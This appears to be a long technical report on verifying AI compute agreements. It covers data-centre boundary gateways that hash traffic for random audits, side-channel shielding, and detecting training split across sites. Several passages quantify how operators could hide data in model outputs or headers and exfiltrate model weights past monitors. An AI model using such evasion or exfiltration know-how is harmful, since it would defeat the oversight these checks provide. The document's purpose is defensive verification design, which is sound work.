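With this design, the verifier never has to see a model's weights or a user's messages. The shaper only counts bytes, so operators can encrypt everything, including NVLink traffic, which a copper tap could then no longer read. The verifier doesn't replay any computation, so it doesn't have to deal with results that differ in the last digits or use a secure facility with hardware that both sides trust. The equipment is ordinary enough that two rival governments could each build a shaper and connect them in series.

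This makes the design most attractive when an agreement has to start quickly and the parties do not trust each other with their secrets. Companies that mainly run agents could still find the lost output unacceptable. Lucid Computing presents the design as a first phase. Taps and replay would follow, to cover the smaller models and fine-tuning jobs that the design can't detect.

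## Recording all traffic at the data centre's boundary

Recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre could help detect the smaller models and fine-tuning jobs that Lucid Computing's design misses. It also needs much less equipment than tapping the links between accelerators, because far less data crosses the boundary.

### Instructions in, results out

Secret computing is of little use to an operator who can't send instructions in and get results out. nacicankaya argues that a verifier who could observe all of this communication perfectly would need no other taps. The verifier would rerun the declared computation on the recorded inputs to find out what the outputs should have been. If everything that left the data centre matches those outputs, no results of secret computing have got out.

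An operator could keep a secretly trained model in the data centre and sell its answers. But those answers would cross the boundary, and a replay with the declared model would not reproduce them.

Cankaya acknowledges in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the proposed gateway prevents the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre but does not prevent the work itself. Users' requests can contain any text, so a verifier can do little to keep hidden instructions out. The protection therefore depends on how large the results are. If 1,000 bits per second could leak out unnoticed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave, but a page of text describing a research finding would take less than half a minute. This makes boundary records better suited to rules about models and large-scale services than to rules about research.

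*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft of Cankaya's system overview, assumes that a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the harm the government would suffer if caught exceeds the expected gain. A member of an agreement loses the first time it is caught, unlike a spy stealing secrets, who can fail many times before succeeding. The verifier can therefore rely on random checks, provided that the consequences of getting caught are severe enough.

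### From a request to an audit

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues first published in April 2026 sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. A user's request and its answer would go through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites any packet header fields that a sender could have used to hide a message. It also holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
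2. A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It leaves out the headers.
3. The prover and the verifier each note when a hash arrives. The gateway doesn't supply the time itself, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
4. The prover stores the contents and a list of which requests and answers went into each hash.
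5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must produce the matching contents, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. Computers in a closed auditing facility recompute the hash, rerun the model and check whether the work followed the rules. By default they release only a minimal verdict.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the prover has to supply both prompts and both answers.

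The size of the groups is a compromise between storage and the computing needed for each check. One hash per packet would produce 200,000 terabytes of hashes a year at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, while one hash per month would mean repeating a month of computing for each check. Very small groups also risk revealing the prover's secrets. A language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could hash each of them in advance and look up which one was in a packet. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this and cuts the verifier's storage to 2,000 terabytes a year.

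Random checks work here as they do for traffic between pods. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

A prover that can't produce contents matching a hash has failed the challenge outright. If the contents match but the replay gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. One reader of Cankaya's overview objected that a cheater could hide among false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya proposes testing the system to find its usual faults and agreeing in advance on how to investigate the rest. The deterrence argument depends on this investigation procedure, which the overview does not specify.

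### How each side checks the other's devices

Two rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the gateway, only one side has to trust each processor, and the other side receives a copy of everything that goes in and out of it. Glass splitters like those used to tap the links between pods make the copies, and they are simple enough for both sides to inspect.

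The hash processor belongs to the verifier, so the prover will worry that it could leak secrets. A splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of every hash, which the prover compares with its own calculation. The processor might still signal to the verifier through the timing of the hashes or small changes in the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a device belonging to the prover, which resends them on its own schedule. This device could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends its output back to the hash processor for comparison.

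Header fields need a different solution, because some of them have to be unpredictable to stop outsiders from hijacking the connection. If either side chose the random numbers for these fields alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its choice later. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100. The result is random as long as one side chose at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them.

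The same principle protects the auditing facility, which handles the prover's actual data. Cankaya proposes at least three separate computer systems, with the prover, the verifier and a third party each trusting a different one. The systems receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree. Ordinary GPUs that nobody trusts can do the heavy computing. They receive the inputs but not the claimed answer, so a compromised GPU can't just repeat it. A dishonest system could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the prover and verifier would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

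*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a similar architecture and offers three other ways to recheck the work privately. The prover could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it inside one that the prover controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result but doesn't reveal its private inputs.

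Such proofs are slow but may be practical for random checks. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce a GPU's rounding, so they can't yet replace exact replay.

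The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### How much data crosses the boundary

A pod of 256 GPUs that only serves users sends out little data. nacicankaya scales up DeepSeek's published figures to a pod of 32 servers, with six processing prompts and 26 generating answers. The 26 servers produce about 385,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's format for live answers wraps each token in a message of up to about 250 bytes, so the pod sends 96 MB/s, or 0.77 gigabits per second. Incoming text adds less than 2 MB/s. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such pods and sends roughly 600 gigabits per second.

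Image services may send more data than text services. In nacicankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model. The difference at the boundary would be much smaller, because packaging the text for sending makes it about 60 times larger.

The estimate covers only users' traffic, and nacicankaya had no data on what else crosses a real data centre's boundary. The cost estimate therefore allows for a hundred times as much traffic, or 60 terabits per second. That would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, just under 0.01% of Colossus 1's $9.3 billion cost.

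Disks to store the contents would cost far more than the gateway. In the table below, a 28-terabyte disk costs €500, the price Cankaya and colleagues give, and the prover keeps everything for a year without compression. The gateway cost in the middle row is for two FPGAs and four transceivers at nacicankaya's prices.

| Size of site | Traffic | Gateway parts | Disks for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
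| 256 GPUs | 0.77 Gb/s | One cheap 10 Gb/s network card | €54,000 |
| 200,000 GPUs | 600 Gb/s | About $12,000 | €42 million |
| 200,000 GPUs, with 100 times the traffic | 60 Tb/s | $885,000 | €4.2 billion |

The cost in the middle row is manageable, at about half a percent of the cost of the site. In the last row, the disks would cost about half as much as the data centre. An error in the traffic estimate is therefore unlikely to make the gateway expensive, but it could make the whole scheme expensive. Storing the messages more efficiently would reduce the cost a lot, since most of each 250-byte message is packaging that the prover could regenerate from the token. An agreement could also let the prover delete records sooner.

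Reliability matters too, because a broken gateway would cut a pod off from its users. nacicankaya estimates that a busy pod could earn $100,000 a day, so operators would probably want spare devices.

Stock exchanges already record their traffic in a similar way. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, used 60 Arista devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic, according to Cankaya. European financial rules require such records, and some traders have strong reasons to hide what they do. This is good evidence that commercial equipment can keep complete records at high speed, but weaker evidence that recording would work under a treaty, because an exchange can trust its own recorders.

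### Can a computer hash traffic fast enough?

The gateway has to hash traffic as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests this on a single link of 400 gigabits per second. The difficulty depends on the size of the frames, the units in which Ethernet carries data. Each second, the link can carry about 33 million 1,500-byte frames, or 595 million of the smallest, 64-byte frames.

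The hashes also have to be long enough that two different frames won't share one by accident. With *N* possible hashes, the first accidental match comes after about √(π*N*/2) frames on average. At 595 million frames per second, that takes nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

Amodo sent traffic from one server to another and tested several algorithms on the receiving server, which had 32 processor cores running two threads each. SipHash and AES-GMAC were the fastest. Both are keyed, so nobody can compute or check their results without a secret key. Amodo tested BLAKE3 as an ordinary hash, which anyone can compute.

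| Frame size | SipHash and AES-GMAC | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | Fell behind | Fell behind |
| 1,500 bytes | Kept up with 48 to 63 threads | Fell behind |
| 4,096 bytes | Kept up with 16 to 32 threads | Fell behind |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up |

For the smallest frames, even the server generating the traffic could not fill the link. Amodo Design also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, which would take up less space than putting a server on every link. The throughput of its built-in encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second, whatever the frame size, because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice.

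The keyed algorithms are poorly suited to the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because the prover needs the key to check the verifier's hashes and these algorithms protect only against people who don't have it. A prover with the key might be able to find different contents that match an old hash. The BLAKE3 results are therefore more relevant to that design, but they are much less encouraging.

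An FPGA may be a better choice than a server. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 copies of a published circuit for SHA-3, a standard unkeyed hash, could handle about 410 gigabits per second using 13% of a chip that costs around $4,000. Amodo plans to test FPGAs but has not yet reported results.

Operators could also make recording easier by sending more tokens in each message. A one-token message is about 250 bytes long, within the range where the server fell behind. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending ten tokens per message to stop the verifier from guessing the contents. This would also reduce the traffic of a 200,000-GPU site to less than 100 gigabits per second.

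### What a replay cannot explain

The record is useful only to the extent that the verifier can explain the outgoing data. The prover could hide messages in any part of that data it was able to choose freely. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* aims to limit how much information could be hidden this way. If a replay allows only one possible token, that token can't carry anything extra, but a choice between two equally plausible tokens can carry one bit.

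The largest remaining problem is that data could be hidden in the models' own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the replay is slightly inexact, about 0.1 bits per token could escape notice. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is serving users and that the operator controls every answer. Exact replay would remove almost all of this capacity.

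nacicankaya estimates that tight rules on everything that leaves would limit the remaining capacity to about 100 bits per second for a site with 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, the same model would take about 2,500 years to leave. The two estimates probably differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how exact the replay is. nacicankaya calls the lower figure an informed guess and considers it the most important unknown in judging whether boundary taps alone are enough.

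Management traffic is harder to account for than a model's answers. Administrators log in, install software and receive reports on the condition of the machines. A verifier can replay some of this traffic, but can't reproduce a GPU's exact temperature at a given moment. An agreement could require shorter and less frequent reports in a fixed format. It's unclear how much this would disrupt normal operations, and Cankaya asks for input from readers with experience of running data centres.

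As on the links between pods, encryption is a serious obstacle only if the hardware hides the keys from the operator. Otherwise, the gateway can hash the encrypted data, and the prover can supply the key later. A freely chosen key could carry a message, so the two sides might have to generate keys jointly, as they do for the header fields.

### Signals that bypass the cables

Even a perfect gateway cannot record data that leaves by another route. In April 2026, nacicankaya considered this a minor risk, citing radio leakage of about 1,000 bits per second at a distance of three metres. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a longer survey, also by Cankaya, that suggests a greater risk. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers radio waves, sound, power cables and cooling water, and cites published experiments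 in which data leaked hundreds to thousands of times faster.

The survey's target is a limit of a few kilobits per second, which is much cheaper to enforce than blocking every signal. At five kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters out of the data centre would take over three years.

The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information:

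*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. A verifier can therefore reduce the rate by weakening the signal or adding noise. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

MIRI proposes doing both. A sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks would block radio waves and sound, and filters would remove signals from the power cables. Jammers inside the enclosure would add noise that the operator can't predict. The verifier could still use sensors to check for suspicious signals, because it controls the jammers and can pause them or subtract their noise. Gaps between racks and breaks in the cooling water would stop vibrations from spreading. Inspectors would make unannounced visits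 and sometimes take equipment apart to look for hidden transmitters.

The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That percentage is at least ten times higher than for the gateway. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to examine them thoroughly would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

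These figures come from three weeks of desk research, and nobody has built a prototype. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need large openings for air, power and fibres. The power filters are probably the most expensive part, and MIRI could not find a reliable bulk price for them.

### How the model was split inside

A record of traffic at the data centre's boundary contains prompts, answers and files, but none of the activations or gradients that the accelerators exchange. An answer looks the same at the boundary regardless of whether the operator used tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, or ran the model on eight GPUs or 72.

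Replay requires the prover to declare the split, because the split affects how the GPUs round their results. The auditors could in principle use these rounding differences to test the declaration, but the recorded answers would be weak evidence because such small differences rarely change the token the model chooses. The prover could also store some activations, as Cankaya suggests, but unless something independent recorded them at the time, the prover could have calculated them afterwards.

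The record is even less informative about training. It may show text entering the data centre and a finished model leaving, but the exchanges that train the model all happen inside. If the text is already inside and the model stays there, the record may contain almost nothing about the run. Taps on the storage network would fill part of this gap.

A verifier could learn a little more by putting a gateway around each pod instead of the whole data centre. If a pod only serves users, its gateway has to handle less than one gigabit per second. The operator could not spread a model over several pods without sending its activations through the gateways, but the record would still not show how the operator had divided the model within a pod. The gateways would be far too slow for the gradients of a large training run, so for training the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole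 cluster or sample the links between pods.

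## Training spread over several data centres

When a training run spans more than one data centre, gradients cross each site's boundary along with users' prompts and answers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet. The companies' runs are far larger and use dedicated cables between known buildings.

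### Who joins sites, and over what

Google has trained this way for several years. It trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of data centres and distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the run over several buildings close together, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025. Google Cloud advertises that its Virgo network can expand across multiple data centres.

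Microsoft connects sites that are much farther apart. GeekWire reports that its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and the Wisconsin site was complete by June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). An optical network called the AI WAN (wide area network) connects them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some repurposed. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that it doesn't carry general cloud traffic. Microsoft's announcements say that the sites can train one model together, but they don't name a model that has used both.

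Smaller companies can now spread training over several data centres too. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber used DriveNets' equipment to join two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster.

### Why tensor traffic stays at home

Developers mostly use data parallelism between sites. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, and NVIDIA tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

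Distance is one reason, because light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a message from Atlanta to Wisconsin takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. In the Llama 3 run, each GPU took part in roughly 500 tensor all-reduces per step and had to wait for each one. If every tensor group had half its GPUs at each site, the distance would add about 2.8 seconds to a six-second step.

The volume would be an even bigger problem. Tensor parallelism reduces 16.5 MB per token, and a step covered about 16.8 million tokens, so each site would send the other about 277 TB per step, whereas the gradients total only 810 GB. Expert parallelism has the same problem because tokens must travel out and back at every mixture-of-experts layer.

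Pipeline parallelism with a single boundary between the sites would send 32 KB per token, or 550 GB per step, in each direction, which is less than the gradients. But a pipeline stops if either site fails, and its messages can't be saved up and sent later. Pipeline training is still possible over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained in this way, with activations compressed up to a hundredfold. An inspector therefore can't assume that all training traffic between sites consists of gradients.

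### Two sites sharing a 405-billion-parameter model

If two sites each hold half the copies of Llama 3 405B and combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce, each site sends 810 GB per step, exactly the size of the gradients. At 6.2 seconds per step, this requires just over one terabit per second in each direction.

The sites can reduce this traffic by exchanging accumulated changes every hundred steps and compressing them. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that 4-bit numbers work almost as well as 16-bit ones. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) send only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This makes a message 146 times smaller than sending every value as a 32-bit number.

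Companies rarely publish how much data they copy between sites for storage and backup, but the sizes are easy to estimate. For Llama 3 405B, a full checkpoint at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 6.5 TB, and the training text, about 15.6 trillion tokens at four bytes each, takes about 62 TB.

| Traffic between the sites | Size of each transfer | Average rate | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 810 GB each way | 1,050 Gb/s | 11,300 TB |
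| Changes every 100 steps, 16-bit | 810 GB each way | 10 Gb/s | 113 TB |
| Changes every 100 steps, 4-bit | 200 GB each way | 2.6 Gb/s | 28 TB |
| Changes every 100 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 11 GB each way | 0.14 Gb/s | 1.5 TB |
| Checkpoint backup every hour | 6.5 TB one way | 14 Gb/s | 156 TB |
| Checkpoint backup every day | 6.5 TB one way | 0.6 Gb/s | 6.5 TB |
| One copy of the training text | 62 TB one way | 5.8 Gb/s for a day | 62 TB |

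Data centres that exchange gradients at every training step send far more data than any plausible backup. If they exchange only every hundred steps, volume no longer reliably distinguishes training from backups, since an operator that backs up a checkpoint every hour sends more. Direction distinguishes them better, because a backup flows one way, while sites that train together send each other similar amounts.

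The inspector also has to measure the specific link that carries the exchange, because company-wide traffic totals would not reveal it. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft's whole backbone can carry over two petabits (2,000 terabits) per second. Even the uncompressed exchange would use only 0.05% of that.

### How far low-communication training has come

In the original DiLoCo, all the groups of chips have to stop and exchange their changes at the same time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that removes both the burst of traffic and the waiting. It divides the model into 24 fragments. After each training step, every group sends one fragment to a central program, which combines the versions that arrive in time and sends back an updated fragment. The groups keep training during this exchange. After 24 steps, the program has updated the whole model,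 and a group that was slow or broken can catch up later.

Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model in this way with eight groups in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a conventional run would reserve extra bandwidth, which Google had not done. A simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight sites and one-second steps shows the bandwidth saving more clearly. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needed 0.84.

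The loss of quality was small. A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for conventional training, and 55.3% on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2%. Compression to four-bit numbers raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09%, but compression to two bits raised it by 32%.

Lidin and colleagues used two-bit numbers successfully, probably because their method stores whatever it leaves out of a message and adds it to later ones. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone could join. Each group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging messages.

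The paper gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit its other figures. At the stated compression, each group's update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The connections were probably faster than reported.

It is also hard to say how much quality this model lost, because nobody trained the same model conventionally on the same data. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B at 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so the comparison shows only that the method produces a working model.

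| Project | Model size | Groups or sites | Data exchanged | Link speed | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | 8 groups in 4 regions | One fragment in 24 at every step | 2–5 Gb/s | Within one point in a test at 9 billion |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups | Compressed changes every 30 steps | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up, as reported | No matched comparison |
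| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design (hypothetical) | 72 trillion | 23 sites | All gradients at every step | 6,000,000 Gb/s | None expected |

Both real runs were small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, one eightieth of Llama 3 405B's total. Estimates of the loss in quality also differ. Epoch AI cites earlier experiments in which going from one DiLoCo group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. Google's results for eight groups are better, but don't cover thousands of groups.

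### Ordinary training over 4,800 kilometres

A company that can afford to lay enough fibre doesn't need any of these methods. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that would use about 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites near existing power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would form a ring 4,800 km long.

The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients come to about 1.1 petabits. Each training step covers about 1.1 billion tokens and takes roughly five seconds. Epoch AI wanted the gradient exchange to add at most 5% to the step time, or a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, and sending the gradients over links of six petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds. The total of about 220 milliseconds is within that limit even if none of the exchange overlaps with computation.

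This network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the buildings. The estimate is based on standard prices for fibre and switches. Getting permits may be harder than getting funding.

### What an inspector could record

Every cable between two sites leaves each building through a terminal, a convenient place for a splitter, where equipment combines many channels of different colours onto one fibre. In Epoch AI's design, each link needs about 120 pairs of fibres with 64 channels per fibre. Tapping both ends of every fibre in the ring would take about 11,000 splitters for 3.7 million GPUs, whereas tapping the links between pods takes about one splitter per GPU. The recorder would need a filter to select one channel. Long-distance equipment would also need its own light-loss calculations, because nacicankaya's cover short links.

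The simplest evidence is a count of bytes in each direction. If two sites exchange equal amounts every few seconds for weeks, they are very probably training a model together. Ordinary DiLoCo instead sends a large burst every few minutes, or less often. Those bursts made DiLoCo detectable in the four-GPU test of interconnect limits, but Decoupled DiLoCo avoids them by sending fragments of similar size at every step. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it would send about 34 GB per step, or a steady 44 gigabits per second. An inspector would notice a flow of that size on a quiet link, but would have trouble telling it from continuous copying between mirrored storage systems.

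Google developed the method mainly to make training more reliable. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, chips split into eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. Companies may therefore adopt the method even inside a single data centre, and the strong, regular traffic pattern that inspectors hope to find between pods could disappear without anyone trying to hide it.

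Automatic classifiers have had some success where operators cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites 95% accuracy in recognising AI training from measurements such as power use and network bandwidth, but notes that accuracy falls when a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers.

Records from both ends of a cable allow a further check. Data leaving Atlanta should arrive in Wisconsin unchanged a few milliseconds later, so the two sets of hashes should match exactly. This check needs no replay, and rounding differences don't matter. A mismatch could mean a faulty recorder or an undeclared branch in the cable. A match shows only that the data arrived unchanged, since an operator who controls both sites could send undeclared work between them and the hashes would still match.

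The check also assumes that the sites send data to each other directly. The groups that trained Covenant-72B instead uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded each other's from there, so matching the records would require the storage company's help. Using a model, Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that traffic monitoring and bandwidth caps alone would not reliably catch training spread over many small sites, and favours chip registries, inspections and whistleblowers.

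### Encrypted links and separate accounts

Operators commonly encrypt long-distance links, because the fibre crosses land they don't control. Some equipment encrypts each packet separately, which leaves its size and timing visible. Other equipment encrypts the whole optical signal, including the filler it sends when there is no data, so the link looks equally busy all the time. An inspector with a tap outside such equipment could not even count the bytes sent. A tap would be more useful on the building's side of the encryption device, where the proposed boundary gateway would sit.

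If every site had a gateway, an inspector could treat each site as a separate unit. The other sites would then count as part of the outside world, and the operator would have to account for everything sent to them, including gradients. The inspector could instead draw one boundary around all the sites, but someone would then have to make sure that nothing else connects to the hundreds of miles of cable between them.

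Storing the full contents of the exchange might just be affordable for the two-site Llama run. At the disk price used for the gateway, storing the 11,300 TB sent in each direction every day would cost about €200,000. Storing both directions for two months would cost €24 million, between 3 and 4% of the cost of such a cluster at Colossus 1 prices. For Epoch AI's design, the disks would cost over €40 million a day for each direction of each link, so the verifier could keep only samples.

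With low-communication training, storing the traffic takes little space, but replaying the training takes more computation. If a site trains separately for a hundred steps before sending a message, that message depends on all of them. The verifier would have to repeat about 1,400 GPU-hours of work to check one message from half of the Llama 3 cluster.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the result also depends on which groups report in time. The central program can log these events, and Google reports that a rerun with the log reproduces the training bit for bit. The log would be very useful to an inspector, although the operator's software writes it.

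A traffic cap on a whole site would work much less well than a cap on a pod. The gradient traffic between two sites depends on the size of the model, not on the number of chips, while traffic with users grows with every chip added. By nacicankaya's estimate, a site with 200,000 GPUs sends its users about 600 gigabits per second. That is more than half of what two sites need to exchange gradients at every step, and over 200 times what they need to exchange 4-bit changes every hundred steps. Whole sites therefore lack the large gap between serving and training traffic that makes pod caps attractive, and the verifier would have to set a separate, much lower cap on traffic between sites.

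### Will single sites grow large enough?

If companies can build big enough data centres, they may rarely need to train across several. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses wherever they can get the power. Links between sites can fail, distant sites complicate scheduling and checkpoints, and each location needs its own permits. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Crusoe, a data-centre company, says that its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming is designed to grow to 10 gigawatts.

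Microsoft's engineers disagree. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, says in the company's announcement that training the largest models now takes several data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) attributes this to large training jobs outgrowing the power and space available at one facility. Microsoft sells access to the network connecting its data centres, so it has an interest in presenting it as necessary, but it has also paid for that network. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, puts Microsoft's deals with fibre companies at more than $10 billion.

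Epoch AI expects companies to spread training across sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts, because utilities prefer smaller loads in different regions and requests to connect 200 megawatts or more can take over four and a half years. According to Epoch AI's study of the power demands of AI training, Google DeepMind has already trained across several campuses, while companies still plan several multi-gigawatt sites by 2030. A developer with several large sites connected by fibre can use one for most runs and combine them for the largest.

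Training over the public internet competes less with single-site training. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest active network of this kind had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. The compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. Frontier companies can afford better hardware and have little reason to join these networks.

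A company that has joined two data centres with enough fibre can start a shared training run without building anything new. For an inspector, whether such links exist therefore matters more than how many runs use several sites. An agreement would need to cover the links even if companies usually train at one site.
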